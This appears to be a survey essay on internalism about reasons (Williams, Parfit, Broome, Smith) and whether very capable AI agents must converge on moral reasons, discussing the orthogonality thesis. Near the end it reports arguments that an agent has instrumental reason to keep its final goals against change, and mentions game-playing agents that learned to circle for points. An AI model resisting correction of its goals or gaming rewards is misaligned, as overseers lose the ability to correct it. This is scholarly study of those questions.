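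Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, objects instead to how Parfit and others read Williams. He lists *On What Matters* among the works that treat internalism as a normative claim, a rule about what people should count as a reason. On this reading, people should check their own motivations before deciding that they have a reason. But someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think this gives them reasons because they want equality, and would misunderstand their own belief if they did. Williams himself criticised people who act out of concern for their own generosity instead of for those they help.

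Queloz therefore distinguishes between a motivation that a person's thinking *expresses* and one that it is *about*. He compares motivations to eyes, which people need to see with but which do not appear in what they see. The link between reasons and motivations becomes visible when someone takes what Williams called the ethnographic stance and makes sense of another person's reasons without sharing them, as an ethnographer does among people with unfamiliar values. People can also take this stance towards themselves.

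If Queloz is right, internalism does not imply that people should think about their own desires when they deliberate, so Parfit cannot object that it does. But Williams's verdict on the indifferent patient and Parfit's objection to it stay the same. Queloz also has to explain how people can keep their moral convictions once they believe that their reasons depend on their motivations. He argues that in Williams's later work, understanding where a conviction comes from sometimes undermines and sometimes strengthens it.

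### Broome on rationality and reasons

After his 1997 reply to Parfit, Broome separated being rational from responding to reasons, which Williams and Parfit both connect. In *Normative requirements* (1999), he argues that reasoning is correct because it follows normative requirements, and that these are not reasons. For example, suppose the man who mistakes petrol for gin believes that he ought to drink what is in the bottle but does not intend to. His thinking has gone wrong, although he has no reason to drink petrol. He could correct it either by forming the intention or by giving up the belief.

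In *Normative practical reasoning*, Broome (2001) applies this idea to action. If someone judges that, all things considered, they ought to do something, this judgement normatively requires them to intend to do it. Broome later called this requirement Enkrasia, in contrast to *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will. It concerns only what people believe they *themselves* ought to do. A criminal who thinks the judge ought to send him to prison is not irrational if he doesn't intend to go.

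Enkrasia is weaker than judgement internalism, because it allows that depression may leave someone unmoved by their own judgement and implies only that this person is not fully rational. It also fits Parfit's view that such a judgement can rationally lead to action without help from a desire. But it does not explain how correct deliberation could lead Owen to believe that he ought to enlist, which Williams also wanted explained. It also gives no grounds for criticising a patient who does not believe that they ought to take their medicine.

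Broome also changed his mind about what makes reasoning correct. In Broome's example, someone intends to visit Venice and believes that people selling handbags will pester them there. "I shall visit Venice" and this belief together imply that they will be pestered, but it would be a mistake to reason from the intention to visit to an *intention* to be pestered. So correct reasoning must depend on rules about which attitudes people may base on which others, as well as on logical relations between the things people believe and intend. Broome calls these rules "basing permissions of rationality".

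Broome (2004), in *Reasons*, denies that reasoning leads people to the beliefs and intentions they have a reason to have. If he is right, correct reasoning is not always a guide to a person's reasons. Someone with a pointless aim may reason correctly to the best means of achieving it. Williams would say that this person has a reason to take those means, provided they have made no mistake. An externalist who accepts Broome's distinction can agree that the reasoning is correct but deny that it gives the person any reason.

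Broome's most direct discussion of Parfit's concept of a reason came later, in *Giving Reasons and Given Reasons* (Broome 2021). It starts from an unusual feature of Parfit's wording in *On What Matters*. Most philosophers would say that the fact that walnuts will kill you *is* a reason not to eat them, whereas Parfit says that this fact *gives* you a reason. Broome calls the fact a "giving reason" and what it gives you a "given reason". A giving reason is easy to define as whatever explains why someone has a given reason. So anyone who uses "reason" in the usual way, for a fact that counts in favour of something, is wrong to call the concept indefinable.

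Parfit's version is harder to refute, but it is unclear what a given reason is. Broome considers whether it is a kind of normative force that pushes you towards not eating the walnuts, and thinks it reasonable to doubt that such forces exist. He suggests that "you have a reason" may mean only "you have reason", which states a relation between you and an act, as "you ought" does, but a weaker one. However, "you have reason" does not allow reasons to be counted, whereas Parfit can say that you have two reasons not to eat walnuts if they will kill you and you also hate the taste. Broome also reports that Ruth Chang, who had discussed the matter with Parfit, told him that Parfit meant nothing special by "gives", but Broome decided to follow the published text.

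Broome also distinguishes between a reason that favours something and a reason that a particular person *has*. If Alex has committed a crime, there is a reason for Alex to be in prison, but many people would deny that Alex has a reason to go there, since getting him there is not his responsibility. Williams thought that only internalism makes a claim about someone's reasons distinctively a claim about *that person*. But if Broome is right, a reason can belong to one person because of their responsibilities, whatever they want.

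Broome concludes that Parfit gives the best version of the view that the concept of a reason is indefinable, but he thinks even this version is false, because the concept can be defined in terms of "ought". If he is right, reasons are less fundamental than Parfit believed. Broome's definition would not help reductive naturalists unless they could also explain "ought" in natural terms, and Parfit could repeat the Normativity Objection against any such explanation.

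## Whether very capable agents must accept the same reasons

Other writers connected the subject of the 1997 symposium with artificial intelligence only later. If Parfit is right that reasons do not depend on motivation, an agent whose motivations are nothing like a human's can have the same reasons as anyone else. Writers on AI want to know whether such an agent would recognise those reasons and act on them if it became intelligent enough.

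### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point. An extremely intelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. Complex goals may take more memory than a very simple system has, and a mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

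Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers, including Parfit, take it to require more. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, which is enough for intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

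The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, because learning something could not then give an agent a new goal by itself. Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on this. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be possible to build an intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an excellent planner might lack the faculty for understanding them.

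### Four premises for convergence

Someone who thinks that all sufficiently capable agents must end up acting on the same reasons has to defend four premises:

1. There are some aims that every agent has reason to have, whatever it wants.
2. A capable enough agent would learn this.
3. Learning it would motivate the agent to pursue those aims.
4. This motivation would prevail over the agent's other aims.

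"Capable" has to mean intelligent in Bostrom's sense. If it meant substantively rational, premise 3 would be true almost by definition, but the argument would not apply to an agent that plans brilliantly and cares about the wrong things.

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it learns every fact about suffering, including how badly those who suffer want it to stop. Williams would deny that this agent has any reason to prevent suffering for its own sake, so he would reject premise 1. Sound deliberation from its desire for paperclips would lead it to prevent suffering only when doing so helped it make more paperclips, perhaps because workers in pain are slow. Williams did think that imagination can create new desires, and a person who vividly imagined someone else's pain might begin to care about it. But most people start with some sympathy, and this agent has none.

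Michael Smith is also an internalist, but he can accept premise 1. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes being fully informed and having coherent desires. He expects all agents to converge on the same desires under these conditions, whatever desires they start with (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If they do, the paperclip agent has a reason to prevent suffering, provided that all fully rational agents would want to prevent it. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that Smith differs from Williams because he counts making one's desires systematically justifiable as part of deliberation. Hills denies that rational deliberation has to include this.

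Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes Smith as holding that claims about normative reasons can be true only if fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that there are grounds for some confidence that they would. Sobel argues that Smith adequately justifies neither claim. If Smith needs everyone to converge, a single fully rational exception would undermine his account. Gilbert Harman proposed a successful criminal as an exception, and *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith has no adequate answer to this case. The paperclip agent looks like another exception. Smith could reply that it is not fully rational, but an agent with only one final goal has no conflicts between final goals to resolve, so it is hard to see why it would be less coherent than a human being.

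Smith argues for convergence partly from history. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, he thinks the tendency of moral debates to end in agreement is good inductive evidence for it. But people may have come to agree for reasons other than the arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to share correct values, gives the example of the Mormon Church. Under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced in 1890 that God had revealed to him that polygamy should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The essay also compares moral reflection to walking, since two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. A paperclip agent's values would differ from ours even before any reflection began.

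Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but rejects convergence, because he thinks the desires an agent ends up with depend on those it started with. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his earlier book was wrong about what makes desires for ends open to rational criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. His argument that every fully coherent agent would want to avoid agony appeals to the nature of agency in this way, and if it works, it supports premise 1. But a machine could be very good at making paperclips without being coherent in Smith's sense.

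Parfit accepts premise 1 without assuming that agents' desires converge. He thinks that what suffering is like gives the paperclip agent a reason to prevent it, whatever the agent wants. But if the agent is only procedurally rational, it might know everything about the causes and effects of suffering and never conclude that it has this reason. It might also reach that conclusion and remain unmoved, since Parfit thinks that such a belief can motivate an agent but need not. An internalist can therefore expect capable agents to converge while an externalist doubts it, so neither view of reasons settles the matter by itself.

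### Whether a capable agent would learn what matters

In *On What Matters*, Parfit claims that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He had been more tentative at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he wrote that nobody could yet predict whether ethics would reach agreement as mathematics does, but that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *On What Matters*, Volumes 1 and 2).

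Parfit's claim is about what people would believe, not what they would want or do, so it supports premise 2 at most. It also applies only to those who use normative concepts, so a machine with no concept of a normative reason does not meet his conditions, however much else it knows.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all accept a correct proof, and if moral truths are similar, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. Sekatskaya claims no more than this because it is still an open question how anyone discovers moral truths. The forum essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* draws a more confident conclusion. It assumes moral realism, the view that there are facts about morality, and argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs,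 and therefore true moral beliefs.

One objection is that the paperclip agent will make fewer paperclips if it gets its physics wrong, but not if it is ignorant of what is worth wanting. Defenders of convergence can answer that reasoning is a general skill, and that an agent able to work out abstract mathematics could work out ethics too. That may be so, but the agent would still have to take up the question. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maker that only ever asks how many paperclips an action would produce. When it rewrites its own program, it asks the same thing about the new program, and never whether making paperclips is justified. Such an agent might study human ethics closely to predict what people will do, but it could do this without forming any view about who is right. So premise 2 is plausible for an agent that sets out to discover what it has reason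 to do, but much less plausible for one that has no use for the answer.

### Whether the belief would motivate

The forum essay next argues that moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it. The essay concedes that this argument fails if moral belief and motivation have no general connection, and gives two arguments for a connection. The first is that ideally rational agents who judge something to be wrong have a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. But this concerns what such agents have reason to do, and the paperclip agent may not be ideally rational. The second is that the belief produces some motivation in sufficiently rational agents, although other motivations could outweigh it.

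Olle Häggström has argued that judgement internalism would supply the connection. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* sets out the argument. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence (an AI vastly more intelligent than humans) would know them. If judgement internalism is also true, it would then have some motivation to act on them. Dung points out that these assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41% favoured internalism and about 45% favoured externalism. Dung also thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the combination Häggström needs is probably less popular than the separate figures suggest.

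Dung replies that judgement internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about what knowledge will do to an agent. Philosophers often discuss amoralists, people who can write excellent papers on ethics but feel no inclination to do what they say they ought to do. Strict judgement internalists allow that there could be such people, but say that they are not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use moral words without fully meaning them. Similarly, judgement internalism allows that a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong.

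This reply makes premises 2 and 3 difficult to defend together. If learning that one ought to prevent suffering requires being moved by it, premise 3 holds, but intelligence alone no longer guarantees that an agent will learn this. If an agent can learn it as it learns chemistry, intelligence may be enough for the learning, but the agent need not be moved by what it learns. Defenders of convergence could insist that an unmoved agent has failed to understand something and is less intelligent to that extent. But as Yudkowsky points out, the agent might still predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about morality. Its supposed lack of understanding would not make it worse at planning.

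Broome's requirement of Enkrasia does not help much here, because an agent that violates it may still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

### Whether the motive would prevail

Even if the paperclip agent came to feel some inclination to prevent suffering, its desire for paperclips might be stronger. Parfit distinguishes a reason's normative force from its motivating force. The reason to prevent suffering may have far more normative force than any reason to make paperclips, but that doesn't mean it will motivate the agent more.

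Sekatskaya accepts that an agent can recognise an obligation without acting on it, since free agents can do wrong. Sekatskaya still concludes that if there are objective moral truths, an AI that is a genuine agent will depart from human values only where those values fail to match the truths. This follows only if the AI acts on the obligations it recognises, which a free agent might not do.

An agent might also try to prevent its goals from changing. Bostrom argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still pursue them. If the paperclip agent began to care about suffering, it would probably make fewer paperclips, which would be bad by its present standards. Dung relies on this point when he argues that a superintelligence could be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.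 Forethought suggests that people may behave similarly. If moral beliefs are strongly motivating, people who do not want to change may avoid acquiring them, as they sometimes avoid hearing about their obligations to give to charity.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges the claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a means required by a goal it has. An agent that gives up its goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so giving it up is not irrational in this way. The paper therefore distinguishes choosing suitable means from choosing ends for good reasons, and argues that only standards for the second could require an agent to keep its goals.

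If this is right, an intelligent agent may be less resistant to changing its goals than Bostrom and Dung suppose, but that would not motivate it to adopt better ones. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one of the paper's authors agreed that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if moral realism is true.

### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version that excludes goals too complex for an agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He sets moral realism aside, since nobody can currently settle that dispute by observation, and asks what people who deny the thesis would have to believe. If all superintelligent machines were bound to converge on a few goals, designers with other goals could not prevent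 it, even if they knew about the problem and tried everything they could think of.

If very capable agents had to accept the same reasons, it would be impossible to build what Armstrong calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone who built an Oracle could connect it to a machine of roughly human intelligence that wanted only paperclips. This machine could ask the Oracle which action would produce the most paperclips and then take that action. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maker. The machine needs only the Oracle's predictions to choose its actions, so the argument does not depend on any view about whether moral beliefs motivate. This makes it a powerful argument against the claim that capable agents must converge.

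Armstrong suspects that convergence seems plausible mainly because of how people describe it. It sounds reasonable to say that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but absurd to say that all highly efficient algorithms would end up performing the same task.

An agent can be possible but very unlikely to exist. The forum essay argues only that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral, and accepts that this does not refute what Yudkowsky calls the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that at least one possible agent design is a paperclip maker. Yudkowsky also defends a strong form, on which a paperclip maker need not be more complicated or less efficient than an agent with any other equally achievable goal. One reader of the essay replied that its premises describe tendencies of unknown strength, which other factors might outweigh, so they cannot show that moral superintelligence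 is likely.

Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that intelligence and morality may be connected because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. Dung answers that an agent can be good at moral reasoning without caring about morality. He also points to reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems to maximise a reward that developers specify. Developers can train very skilled systems on trivial rewards, and some systems for playing video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems.

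*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But Bostrom does not need to assume that they are separate in every real system. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney reads the orthogonality thesis more modestly: training an AI to be very intelligent does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. That would be true even if intelligence and values usually developed together, and values that develop alongside intelligence need not be good.

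Bostrom expects the way people build an AI to affect its goals. He thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than human-like values. But he also thinks that a digital copy of a human mind might inherit that person's motivations and keep some of them as it became more intelligent. If these included concern for others, the AI could have a reason to prevent suffering even on Williams's view, because sound deliberation from what it already cared about could motivate it to do so.
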